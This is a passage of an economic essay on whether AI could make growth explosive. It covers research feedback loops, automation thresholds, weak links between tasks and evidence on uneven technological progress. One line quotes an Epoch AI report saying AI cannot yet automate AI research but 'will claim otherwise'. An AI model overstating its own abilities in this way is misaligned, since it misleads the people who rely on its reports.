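In the examples of steady progress, TFP rose by 1% a year regardless of AI. AI that can do the work of a chemist or an engineer would probably make it rise faster, and the effect would compound, because new discoveries raise output, people spend part of the extra output on computing power, and AI uses that computing power to make more discoveries. Models that hold non-AI technology fixed, such as GATE, leave out this feedback loop.

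### Machines that do research

Aghion and colleagues illustrate the loop with a model economy in which people make the goods and machines do the research. Output is technology times labor (Y = A × L). People invest a share of output in machines, so research effort grows in line with output. A 1% improvement in technology therefore leads to 1% more research. If the returns to research are above one, that research eventually improves technology by more than 1%. Each round of improvement is then larger than the last, and output becomes infinite at a finite date.

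If the returns are below one, each round is smaller than the last. At the usual estimate of one third for the whole economy, the first 1% leads to a further 0.33%, then 0.11%, and the total over all rounds is 1.5%. Trammell and Korinek find the same multiple in long-run growth. Technology grows at a third of the population growth rate if people do the research, and at half that rate if machines do it. If the population grows by 1% a year, machine research therefore raises technology growth from 0.33% to 0.5% a year. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing in a pond, where better fishermen do not increase the number of fish.

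Machines could still bring a large temporary burst of progress. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, if AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and this computing capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Forty more months at that pace would allow 160 million, if all the chips were used for research. Total research effort would then be 17 times what people supply today. With returns of one third, technology would eventually be 2.6 times as productive.

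The full gain from extra research can take decades to arrive. Suppose research effort doubles while TFP is growing by 1.5% a year, and λ is one, so that two teams achieve twice as much as one. After ten years, technology is 11% better than it would have been, out of an eventual gain of 26%. Half of the gain arrives within 12 years. If λ is one half and the eventual gain is the same, half of it takes 27 years. Trammell and Korinek point out that the standard estimates pin down only the ratio of λ to β, so we can't use them to tell which speed is right.

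The loop is much stronger when machines also make goods. Let f_Y be the share of labour tasks in goods production that AI does, f_A the share of tasks it does in research, and r_A the returns to research. With an elasticity of substitution of one, Aghion and colleagues' condition for hyperbolic growth becomes

f_A × r_A / ((1−α)(1−f_Y)) > 1

The term 1/((1−α)(1−f_Y)) is the multiplier from the case of partial automation. The condition can hold when both f_A and f_Y are below 100%. Jones has since noted that the last step of the published proof was wrong and that Trammell supplied a correct one, so the result still holds.

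The fully automated economy described earlier, Y = A × K, shows how much the loop can add. Growth starts at 4.3% a year, with A rising by 1% a year. If A keeps rising at that pace, growth reaches 7.2% after 30 years and 11% after 60. If AI also does all the research, with research effort proportional to K, returns of one third and λ equal to one, growth reaches 8.3% after 30 years and 25% after 60, and output becomes infinite before year 80. Even in this extreme economy, AI's help to research adds only about 1 percentage point to growth after 30 years, but it adds 14 points after 60.

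### Four sectors in one loop

Davidson and colleagues add the AI industry. Their model economy has one sector that produces goods and three that research AI software, computing hardware and general technology (the A in the production function). In each sector, people do some of the tasks and AI does the rest. The supply of AI workers depends on how efficient the software is, how much computing a dollar buys and how much people spend on computing. That spending rises in line with output.

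To find out whether growth explodes, suppose that the number of AI workers rises by 1%, and follow the consequences through each sector:

- In goods production, AI does a share f_Y of the labour tasks. Output rises by f_Y percent once ordinary capital has grown to match.
- In software research, effort rises by f_S percent, so software improves by f_S × r_S percent, where r_S is the returns to software research.
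- In hardware research, chips improve by f_H × r_H percent in the same way.
- In general research, A rises by f_A × r_A percent. Output rises by more than that, by f_A × r_A / (1−α) percent, because people invest part of the gain in more machines.

Better software and better chips yield more AI workers for each dollar, and higher output means more dollars. The four effects therefore add up to a second increase in the number of AI workers. If this increase is larger than the original 1%, the next will be larger still, and growth is hyperbolic. The condition is

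f_Y + f_S·r_S + f_H·r_H + f_A·r_A/(1−α) > 1

If the sum is below one, the rounds shrink toward zero and growth settles at a constant rate, higher than without AI. When f_S and f_H are zero, the condition is the same as Aghion and colleagues'.

Davidson and colleagues put the returns at about 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for general research. With a labour share of 0.6, the last term becomes 0.32/0.6, or about 0.53, and the condition is

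f_Y + f_S + 5f_H + 0.53f_A > 1

Automating a given share of tasks in chip research contributes five times as much as automating the same share in goods production, and more than nine times as much as in general research.

The figures for hardware and general research come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares how fast technologies improved with how fast the research behind them grew. Keeping up the regular doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, but the returns to chip research are still high because chips have improved so quickly. In the paper's 2017 working version, progress per researcher in chips falls by about 7% a year while chips improve by 35% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a β of 0.2, and hence returns of 5. For the whole economy, progress per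 researcher falls by about 5% a year while TFP grows by only 1.5%, which gives a β of 3.4. Davidson and colleagues use 3.1, which they take from the 2020 version.

Returns to research vary widely around the average for the economy. In the working paper, β is between 3.7 and 7.2 for wheat and corn, which implies returns of roughly 0.14 to 0.27. For the sales of listed companies, β is 1.1, which implies returns of about 0.9. The benefit of AI in general research may therefore depend a good deal on which research it speeds up.

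### How much a model loses by leaving this out

The table shows the share of tasks AI must do for growth to become hyperbolic, if it does the same share in every sector listed. The bottom row gives Davidson and colleagues' results, and the other rows follow from their formula.

| Sectors in which AI does tasks | Threshold without general research | Threshold with general research |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | 100% | 65% |
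| Goods and software research | 50% | 40% |
| Goods, software research and hardware research | 14% | 13% |

How much it matters to leave general research out of a model depends on what else the model includes. Adding general research cuts the threshold by about a third in a model where AI is used only in goods production, but changes the threshold by only one percentage point in a model where AI already improves software and chips.

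GATE moves from the bottom row of the table to the top row as the simulation proceeds. At first, its hardware and software research provide strong feedback, so AI's help with general research would matter little to whether growth takes off. But Epoch AI capped hardware and software efficiency. Once GATE reaches those caps and AI does every task, goods production is the only remaining source of feedback and the sum is exactly one, so growth levels off at a constant rate. If AI then contributed anything to general research, the sum would exceed one and growth would be hyperbolic.

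Leaving out general research matters more for growth below the threshold. Davidson and colleagues find that AI has to do 8% of tasks to double the economy's long-run growth rate if general research is included, and 11% if it is not. A growing AI workforce raises output directly by doing more of the work of making goods. General research adds about half as much again, because a higher A makes all production more efficient. Software and chip research raise the output of goods only indirectly, by making AI more plentiful.

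These comparisons understate the loss from freezing TFP in a model such as GATE. Setting f_A to zero removes AI's contribution to general research, but human researchers go on improving general technology as before. GATE leaves out both sources of progress, so the full loss is the steady progress that people would have made anyway plus whatever AI would have added to it.

Davidson and colleagues also simulated how long an explosion would take. If AI does 15% of the tasks in every sector, output becomes infinite after about 16 years, and if it does 20%, after about 9. If AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else, it takes less than six years. In this last case the sum is 0.05 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.03, or 1.33, of which general research supplies only 0.03. At 20% in every sector the sum is higher, at 1.51, yet the explosion comes later. So the sum determines whether growth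 explodes, but not how soon. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues for a wider audience, warns that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to explode.

### How far to trust the thresholds

The dates are less reliable than the thresholds because the simulation starts from investment rates that don't match the real economy's. Both also depend on an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, which rules out weak links, although Davidson and colleagues find that explosive growth can still occur despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The model also assumes that research depends only on effort, when much of it has to wait for physical experiments.

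The r_A estimate of 0.32 is probably too high for research outside computers and software. Bloom and colleagues measured it from TFP growth in the whole economy, which includes the gains from those two fields. Davidson and colleagues give the two fields separate terms, so their formula counts some of the same progress twice. If the true figure were half as large, the threshold for goods and general research together would rise from 65% to 79%, but the threshold for all four sectors would rise only from 13% to 14%.

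r_A could also be higher when machines do the research. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that the average ability of researchers fell as more people went into research. A laboratory that runs copies of its best AI system avoids this decline, and Ekerdt and Wu estimate that returns without it are about three fifths. The threshold for goods and general research would then be 50%. AI might also combine more ideas at once than a human brain can hold, or benefit from being one large system rather than many separate researchers.

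A less obvious weakness of this calculation is that general technology helps AI only by raising output, although chip research may also benefit directly from progress in other industries. Suppose that half of the past improvement in chips came from such progress and kept pace with general technology. The returns to chip research itself would then be 2.5 instead of 5, and the threshold without automated general research would rise from 14% to 22%. With automated general research, the threshold would fall to about 11%, because each general discovery would improve chips directly as well as raise the output that funds more of them. Leaving out automated general research would then double the threshold, whereas in Davidson and colleagues' figures it adds only one percentage point. The one-half share is invented, but the example shows that their small figure depends partly on how they modeled the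 links between fields.

All of this assumes that growth has stayed steady because discoveries get harder to find. Trammell's *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* sets out economists' rival explanation, in which a larger research workforce develops more kinds of product but does not improve each of them any faster. Bloom and colleagues tried to settle the matter by showing that progress per researcher falls even within single products. But firms may switch to a new product when an old one becomes hard to improve.

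If the rival view is right, AI researchers might do less than the formula implies. Perhaps no team, however large, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. Growth under full automation would then keep accelerating as robots that build robots steadily improved, but output would stay finite at every date. Trammell also considers a less plausible possibility, that the economy has wasted enormous research effort on trivially different products. In that case, AI researchers could speed up growth dramatically by coordinating better, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than human researchers. Trammell guesses that discoveries getting harder explains most, but not all, of the slowdown in progress per researcher.

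Firms also need a reason to do the research. An inventor profits only until a rival brings out something better, and AI helps the rival too. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose between radical inventions, which combine distant fields and often fail, and safer small improvements. As AI takes over more research tasks, firms may at first attempt more radical inventions. But past some point, new products supersede old ones so quickly that radical inventions are no longer profitable to attempt, and firms turn to small improvements. Knowledge may still grow faster because the small improvements come more often, but in some simulations its growth slows. In a related model by Aghion and colleagues, AI speeds up only the first of two steps in an invention. This weakens the incentive to carry out the second step, and growth can fall.

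### Research or broad automation?

Several heads of AI companies expect AI to benefit the world mainly through science. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett disputed this in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They start from US growth accounts for 1988 to 2022, when output per hour rose by about 1.9% a year and TFP by 0.8%. Privately funded research added about 0.2 percentage points a year, and they attribute a similar amount to public research. R&D would then account for only about a fifth of labour productivity growth. About half came from extra capital, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

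The same reasoning suggests that AI would add more value by automating labour broadly than by automating research. Erdil and Barnett estimate that a 1% increase in labour raises US output by about 0.6%, roughly five times as much as a 1% increase in research. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. In a discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, one of the two authors stressed that they were comparing how much output responds to each increase, and did not mean that technological progress matters little. Progress also needs infrastructure, tools and ordinary labour, which broad automation would supply.

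The one-fifth figure is probably too low, because it treats extra capital as a separate cause of growth. Without better technology, people would have run into diminishing returns and stopped adding machines. If each point of TFP growth eventually raises output per worker by 1/0.6 points, as in the formulas above, research accounts for about 0.7 of the 1.9 points, or 35%, which is still a minority. Erdil and Barnett's accounts also matter for r_A, because Bloom and colleagues' estimate attributes all TFP growth to research. If research caused only half of that growth, r_A would be about half as large, and the threshold of 79% would apply.

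Davidson and colleagues' formula largely supports Erdil and Barnett on general research. A given share of general research tasks contributes about half as much to the explosion condition as the same share of goods tasks, and automating general research alone can never meet the condition. This support does not extend to chip research, which has a weight of 5 and a small workforce, though Erdil and Barnett concentrate on software.

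*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the essay it responds to leaves out the feedback loop in chip technology.

The two sides also disagree about timing. Erdil and Barnett think AI will take over many ordinary jobs before it can replace researchers, whose work involves much more than reasoning. They reviewed 14 tasks that a US government survey lists for medical scientists and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of them, but for only one of the five most important. The others involve tasks such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They argue that by the time AI can do all 14, it will already have transformed the rest of the economy.

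According to the reply, AI research, at least, will probably be an early target for automation. AI researchers earn a lot, so replacing them pays even if AI workers are expensive to run. In research, unlike in surgery, one big success can make up for many failures. Regulators rarely require a human to do the work, and AI companies understand this work better than any other kind.

Erdil and Barnett's point about timing is strongest against full automation of research, but the thresholds in Davidson and colleagues' model are far lower. Six tasks out of 14 is 43%, well above 13%, although a count of tasks is a poor measure of the time each one takes. The outcome depends on whether the remaining tasks hold the others back, and Erdil and Barnett suspect that they do. They observe that programming tools and laboratory equipment have already automated much research without dramatically accelerating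 science.

### How much research AI does now

No published figure corresponds to f_A, the share of general research tasks that AI does. Trammell and Korinek cite a study that ranked scientists and researchers first among 11 occupational groups in exposure to language models, but exposure means only that AI could help with the work.

Evidence on actual use is mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues describe a study by Hao and others of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025, in which natural scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics shrank by nearly 5%. The threefold difference doesn't measure what AI adds, since productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools, and a paper is not a fixed amount of progress. A narrower range of topics would lower λ, because researchers with similar tools are more likely to duplicate one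 another's work.

AI can broaden research too. Bazzichi and colleagues also cite Hill and Stein's study of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. After its introduction, basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures increased relative to research on those with known structures. Other studies that Bazzichi and colleagues review find that AI helps drug development most with drugs of medium novelty, and in firms with enough expertise to weed out false leads.

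Epoch AI wrote in the subtitle of *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D but "will claim otherwise". The formula requires less than full automation, though, because AI that cannot do research unaided may still write code and run experiments for human researchers.

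## When slow-improving tasks limit the gains from AI

Davidson and colleagues base their thresholds for explosive growth on an elasticity of substitution of one, which means that plenty of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. The Stanford economist Charles Jones thinks it usually cannot, and that AI will therefore speed up growth only gradually. He points out that Apple has to design, build, advertise, sell and support the iPhone to profit from it, and a failure at any of these steps wastes much of the work done at the others. Similarly, one faulty rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A company that perfects 17 of its 20 steps may gain little, because the other three still hold it back.

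### What infinite software would be worth

Jones calculates that if the United States had infinite software today, Americans would be about 2% richer. Software makes up about 2% of GDP, and the gain follows from the formula for unlimited inputs given earlier, (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)), where s is the inputs' share of costs and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is one half, the exponent is −1, and the gain from a small industry almost equals its share. When σ is 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti normally use, the gain from infinite software is less than 1%.

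They make the same calculation for all work that can be done from home on a computer, which they assume accounts for half of all labour income and a third of GDP. With an elasticity σ of 0.3, an infinite supply of such work raises GDP by just under a fifth. The table shows how quickly this gain changes with σ.

| Elasticity of substitution | GDP multiplied by, infinite software | GDP multiplied by, infinite cognitive work |
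|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.007 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 38 |

These are the gains before anyone changes jobs. If σ is 0.3 and all the displaced office workers move to manual jobs and do them as well as existing workers, GDP is 48% higher instead of 19%. Once firms have added machines in proportion, it is 2.7 times as high. Many accountants would make poor electricians, and retraining takes years, so the 19% figure is a fair guide to the first few years but not to the long run.

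The software example also covers only tasks that software already does. Better software matters more when it lets machines take over work that people still do, and most of Jones and Tonetti's paper is about such automation.

### Dating seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti wanted to know how much of past growth came from automation. In their model, machines or people can do each task:

output of task i = m_i × K_i + n_i × L_i

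K_i and L_i are the capital and the workers that a firm assigns to the task, m_i is the amount that one unit of capital gets done, and n_i is the amount that one worker gets done. Both can improve at a different pace in every task. A third kind of productivity, q, raises output whoever does the work, for instance when a product gets better. TFP growth is then

g_q + g_n + s_K × (g_m − g_n)

where g_m is the average growth of machines' productivity in the tasks machines do, g_n is the same for people, g_q is the growth of q, and s_K is capital's share of income. The last term is the bonus from using machines that improve faster than people do. It counts only in proportion to what the economy spends on machines.

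Official statistics report TFP growth and capital's share, but not g_m or g_n. To separate the two, Jones and Tonetti start from output per worker, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, which grew by 2.3% a year in US private business between 1950 and 2023. Automation itself contributes to this growth by concentrating workers on fewer tasks. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks every year, this adds x/(1−σ) to annual growth. With x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, the contribution is 2.4 points, slightly more than the whole 2.3%. Their estimate for people's own improvement and other progress, given earlier, is therefore slightly below zero. To explain TFP growth of 1.2% a year, machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people.

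No statistical agency records the share of tasks that machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate it. They asked it to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for an industry, all of which existed in 1950 and could in principle be done by people. They then asked what percentage of each task machines did at intervals of about ten years, and averaged the answers. For private business as a whole, the estimated share was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

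The figure of 3.6 points is a minimum if firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as solving equations, is often easy to automate, while walking and handling objects are not. The table gives their results by industry.

| Sector | TFP growth per year | Machines' lead over people, points per year (minimum) | Share of TFP growth lost if automation had stopped (minimum) |
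|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, from 1950 | 1.2% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture, from 1950 | 3.3% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers, from 1987 | 12.8% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, from 1987 | 1.7% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail, from 1987 | 1.7% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software, from 1987 | 1.8% | 3.8 | 50% |

### Why better machines need new tasks

The last column gives Jones and Tonetti's estimate of how fast TFP would have grown if machines had kept improving at their actual pace but had never taken over another task. The loss is so large because capital's share of income, which was 42% in private business in 2023, would have been close to zero if machines still did only the tasks they did in 1950. As looms and tractors improve, their work becomes so cheap that people spend hardly anything on it. Making it even cheaper then adds almost nothing to growth, so the bonus term in the equation vanishes however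 fast machines improve.

Wider automation also achieves little without better machines. Switching a task from workers to machines saves a firm nothing in itself, and if machines then stopped improving, few other tasks would become worth automating. Better machines and wider automation are therefore complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable.

Most of the machines in this history, such as tractors, presses, conveyor belts and, later, computers running ordinary software, did not use AI. For AI to continue the pattern, someone has to build the equipment it needs to do new tasks. If AI kept getting better at the work it already does but never spread to other work, the economy would resemble an American economy in which no new tasks were automated after 1950.

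The 87% figure does not measure what would have happened if the government had banned new automation, because inventors who could not replace workers would have worked on something else. It also varies with the elasticity σ, from 57% when σ is 0.1 to 134% when σ is 0.5, which would mean that TFP would have fallen without automation's contribution.

The dates that ChatGPT supplied are a more serious weakness. If firms automated at half the measured rate, the gap between how fast machines and people improve in private business would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and in software it would turn negative. In the January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the "weak link" in their results. In that draft, they estimated the gap at 5 points or more in every sector and found that essentially all TFP growth since 1950 would have disappeared without new automation. A summary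 of their February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes "around half" of past growth to automation. The March version, the source of the figures above, lies between the two. Even without these estimates, it is plausible that machines improve faster than people, but the forecasts depend on the size of the gap, which is still uncertain.

### Two simulations

To simulate future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends a constant share of output on research, and the returns to research are one third. New ideas improve machines quickly and people slowly, with people improving by an assumed 0.5% a year. Machines then take over more tasks in both research and production, which raises output and, with it, research spending. The simulation starts in 2020 and has two versions, which differ in how fast machines improve.

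In the first version, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they did in private business as a whole. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. For about 75 years, the results look the same whether machines eventually do every task or leave 3% of tasks to people forever.

In the second version, machines throughout the economy improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, as they did in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person. Jones and Tonetti stress how long this takes even with such rapid improvement. The date assumes that the economy moved onto this path in 2020, but no such jump in growth occurred then. If the same path began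 in 2026, income would become infinite in the mid-2060s.

Faster AI alone would not lead to infinite income, because welding robots, cranes and hospital equipment would also have to improve as fast as computers have. Much of the difference between the 2.5% growth and infinite income scenarios therefore comes from their assumptions about non-AI technology.

Jones showed newer results in May 2026 and renamed the second version "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The first, slow version has hardly changed since March, with income in 2060 now 15% above trend instead of 13%. The second version has become a good deal faster, with growth reaching 13% in 2040 instead of just under 10%.

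Jones still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He compares AI with self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after they completed a desert race in 2005.

### How fast automation has to be

Weak links limit growth only while they remain. In *What if we could automate invention?*, a plain-language account of the model by Aghion and colleagues, Clancy concludes that automating invention makes growth accelerate rapidly only if the automation is complete, at least when the steps left to people are important enough. This is correct if people keep a fixed share of the tasks. But Davidson and colleagues show that if that share shrinks fast enough, growth can also explode while people still do some of the work.

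Jones and Tonetti's equations make it possible to say how fast. Let h be the share of tasks left to people, and suppose that machines do all the others at practically no cost. Output per person is then proportional to

n × h^(−1/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.3, output rises 2.7-fold each time h halves. If h shrinks at a constant rate x, output per person grows at the constant rate g_n + x/(1−σ). For growth to stay at 30% a year, machines would have to take over about a sixth of the remaining human tasks every year, roughly ten times the rate that Jones and Tonetti measured for the period since 1950.

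For growth to become explosive in the mathematical sense, automation has to speed up as the economy grows. Suppose that whenever output rises by 1%, the extra research eventually shrinks h by ε percent. This raises output by another ε/(1−σ) percent. If that is more than 1%, each round is larger than the last, so the condition is

ε > 1 − σ

With σ at 0.3, each gain is larger than the last only if ε exceeds 0.7. If ε is 0.8, a first gain of 1% leads to a second of 1.14% and a third of 1.31%, and growth explodes even though people always have some tasks left to do. If ε is 0.5, the second and third gains are 0.71% and 0.51%, and the gains from all rounds add up to 3.5%.

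A rough historical estimate of ε is the automation rate divided by the growth rate of output. For private business, this is 1.7% divided by 3%, or 0.57, which is too low to reach the critical level. Jones and Tonetti also count people's own slow improvement, which brings the economy to 95% of that level. In the computer version, where the automation rate is 4%, the economy is at about twice the critical level.

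Private business is so close to the boundary that small errors matter. If machines had taken over 2% of the remaining tasks each year instead of 1.7%, the same formula would put the economy 12% above the critical level. The first simulation is therefore good evidence that past patterns imply slow growth for several decades, but poor evidence about whether growth would eventually explode.

### Is AI a different kind of machine?

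Responding to the January draft in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI. Coey argues that a growth economist could have built it ten years ago and that it extrapolates from decades in which AI did very little. Coey also proposes several changes.

One way to extend the model is to add digital workers to each task alongside people and machines. Their number would grow with investment in AI, which would relieve the shortage of human labour. This reasonably describes what AI already does in programming. But digital workers can relieve a weak link only if they can do the task. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may keep for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring an old building. A data centre cannot do either without a robot, so a modeller who added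 digital workers to every task would repeat the omission in GATE. The model's machines already include computers, and their number can already grow. Its results would change if AI spread to new tasks faster than earlier machines did.

Coey also points out that the model has a single stock of ideas, which improves all machines together. Real companies choose what to work on, and they have strong reasons to work on the bottleneck because, as Jones observes, weak links are scarce and so earn high returns. However, the same rewards existed throughout the period since 1950, and machines still took over only about 2% of the remaining tasks each year. The objection therefore depends on AI making the research itself easier. Coey thinks it might, by helping scientists find and combine earlier work and choose better experiments. A model with a single stock of ideas also cannot represent AI research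 that improves AI, the loop at the centre of Davidson and colleagues' model.

Another objection is that in the model, a better machine can replace a worker at a task but can't help the worker do it. If people and machines did the hardest tasks together, progress in surgical instruments or power tools would strengthen a weak link without removing the human. This is plausible, and it would make non-AI technology more valuable than the simulations imply. Coey concedes that extensions to the model are far easier to propose than to build. The historical estimates also give little support to this extension, because any such gains should appear as people getting better at their tasks, and Jones and Tonetti found almost no improvement of that kind.

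Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post written after one of Jones's talks, accepts the model but disputes the dates. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to match a typical human worker by about 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. The post bases these forecasts on the steady rise in the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the research group METR, and on similar trends in other tests of cognitive work. It extends these trends to physical work, which the tests do not cover.

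An elasticity below one makes any slow-growing input a limit on growth, whether it is nurses or electricity. This remains true when the weak links are no longer human labour, although Bayesian Investor says the elasticity then stops mattering. In the same post, Bayesian Investor expects energy to constrain growth after 2030 and says ordinary hardware engineering is now the main constraint on robots. If so, the weak links would move from human labour to non-AI technology. Growth could still be very fast, because people can build power plants and motors much faster than they can raise and train more workers.

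### How low is the elasticity?

Jones and Tonetti base their value of 0.3 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. A review of these studies by Gechert and colleagues finds an average of 0.3, while Oberfield and Raval estimate 0.5 to 0.7 and Young 0.4 to 0.5. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than the one between capital and labour, because a firm facing higher wages can also automate whole tasks, and the studies count this as substitution. The argument is sound within their model, but none of these estimates measures substitution between cognitive and physical work, which matters most for AI. Bayesian Investor reports that their later draft lowers the value to 0.2. GATE uses about 0.6, which makes its bottlenecks weaker.

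Jones and Tonetti also cite the share of US business income that goes to computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously. If the elasticity were above one, the share should have risen as computing became abundant. They conclude that the elasticity is below one, and the direction of the change supports this.

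The size of the fall in computers' share of income is harder to reconcile with an elasticity of 0.3. If computing power had grown a thousandfold relative to output after 2000 and computers had kept doing the same tasks, an elasticity of 0.3 would have cut their share by a factor of ten million. The actual fall, from 4.3% to 3.0%, implies an elasticity of about 0.95 under the same assumptions. Jones and Tonetti's model can explain the difference, because computers kept taking over new tasks, which held up their share. But then the computer share alone is not enough to determine whether the elasticity is 0.3 or 0.9. At 0.9, infinite cognitive work would multiply GDP by 38, compared with 1.2 at 0.3.

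Some estimates are far higher. *Comment on Barnett 2025*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Barnett's calculation based on the switch to remote work during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many tasks moved online almost overnight, which suggests that remote work can easily replace in-person work. If AI made the remote workforce 1,000 times as large, output would rise 300-fold under Barnett's optimistic elasticity of 10. Under his pessimistic value of 0.5, it would rise by a factor of 1.5 to 3, depending on how many people changed jobs.

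According to the critique, an equation with one constant elasticity, fitted to past changes, was never meant for a thousandfold increase. This is a strong objection to a value of 10. In 2020, companies moved online the work that was easiest to move, such as meetings and lectures, while work such as plumbing stayed in person. But Jones and Tonetti also extrapolate from ordinary changes in wages and machine prices to an infinite supply of some tasks. The true elasticity could be lower than theirs over such a range, because the easy replacements run out first. It could also be higher over several decades, because builders with almost free design work and scarce electricians would have a strong incentive to design houses that need less wiring on site.

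## Evidence on whether uneven technological progress slows growth

Estimates of how easily firms can replace labour with machines don't settle how far slow progress elsewhere would hold AI back. Past periods when some technologies advanced much faster than others provide another kind of evidence. Between 1990 and 2010, the number of US patents issued each year rose from 99,000 to 208,000, and electronics and information technology accounted for about 87,000 of the increase. Yet US productivity has grown very little since the mid-2000s. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024) argue in *Bottlenecks* that this is partly because progress was so uneven.

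### Innovation that depends on suppliers

Their hypothesis is that an industry innovates on the back of its suppliers' innovations. A car maker with better engine software and safety sensors still cannot build a new kind of car if batteries, drivetrains and tyres stay the same. In their model, the rate at which industry i innovates is

H( Σ α_ij × h(A_j) )

where A_j is the technology of supplier j, α_ij is that supplier's share of the industry's spending on inputs, and H and h are rising functions. The shape of h decides whether unevenness matters. If h flattens out, a given improvement helps less in an advanced supplier than in a backward one, so uneven progress produces less innovation than even progress with the same average. If h gets steeper, the leading suppliers matter most and unevenness helps.

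These bottlenecks differ from the weak links in Jones and Tonetti's accounting. Acemoglu and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between inputs in production at one, so bad batteries don't cap output. They only slow the invention of better products.

To find the shape of h, Acemoglu and colleagues followed 462 US manufacturing industries through six five-year periods from 1977 to 2007. Government input-output tables show what each industry buys from every other. For each industry and period, they calculated the average TFP growth of its suppliers and the variance of that growth, a standard measure of how widely numbers spread around their average, with bigger suppliers counting for more. Leaving aside effects common to all industries in a period, their main estimate is

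TFP growth = 0.81 × suppliers' average growth − 0.74 × variance of suppliers' growth

Suppose a drone maker buys half its parts from chip makers and half from battery makers. If chips and batteries both improve by 30% over five years, the equation predicts that these improvements add 24 percentage points to the drone maker's own TFP growth. If chips improve by 60% and batteries not at all, the average improvement is still 30%, but the contribution falls by about a quarter, to 18 points.

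Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that doubling the variance lowers TFP growth by about 0.9 percentage points in their preferred version, which allows each industry its own trend. That is about half of average growth, which was 1.8% per five-year period. The variance of TFP growth across manufacturing industries rose from about 0.002 before the mid-1970s to about 0.006, partly because TFP grew faster in computers, storage devices and semiconductors than in other industries. Makers of pharmaceuticals, basic chemicals and turbine generators were among the laggards that did most to hold other industries back. Makers of surgical instruments and industrial valves were among those held back.

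Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that US manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast in 1997–2007 if the variance had stayed at its 1977–1987 level. Average TFP growth over five years would have been 6.5% instead of 3.3%. They call such figures suggestive and far from definitive.

### How solid is the estimate?

An industry and its suppliers might slow down together for some unrelated reason. To test for this, Acemoglu and colleagues used only the part of US suppliers' growth that they could predict from the same industries in France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The estimate barely changed. They also found that future unevenness among suppliers does not predict slower growth today, as it might if both reflected a long-running trend.

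Another of their checks, which looks at unevenness among an industry's customers, gives the hypothesis less support. Customers supply no parts, so unevenness among them should matter little if the hypothesis is right. But in the version with industry trends, it predicts slower growth almost as strongly as unevenness among suppliers does, with a coefficient of −0.53 against −0.63. Many industries buy from and sell to the same firms, which may explain some of this. The variance may also reflect something other than missing parts.

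Much of the evidence comes from computing. When computers and electronics are excluded, the coefficient on variance is still negative, but its margin of error is nearly five times as wide. Acemoglu and colleagues also repeated the analysis with patents, using citations in place of purchases, and found that fields patent less when the fields they draw on advance unevenly. When they left out the class of patents that includes computers, the coefficient shrank from −0.96 to −0.10, too small to distinguish from zero.

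The estimated size of the effect is also unstable. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson's April 2023 draft of *Bottlenecks* put manufacturing TFP growth in 1997–2007 at −1.6%, and estimated that it would have been 3.1% if the variance in productivity growth had stayed at its earlier level. The draft weighted industries by value added, while the published paper weighted them by sales, and this change was enough to turn the estimated fall in productivity into a rise.

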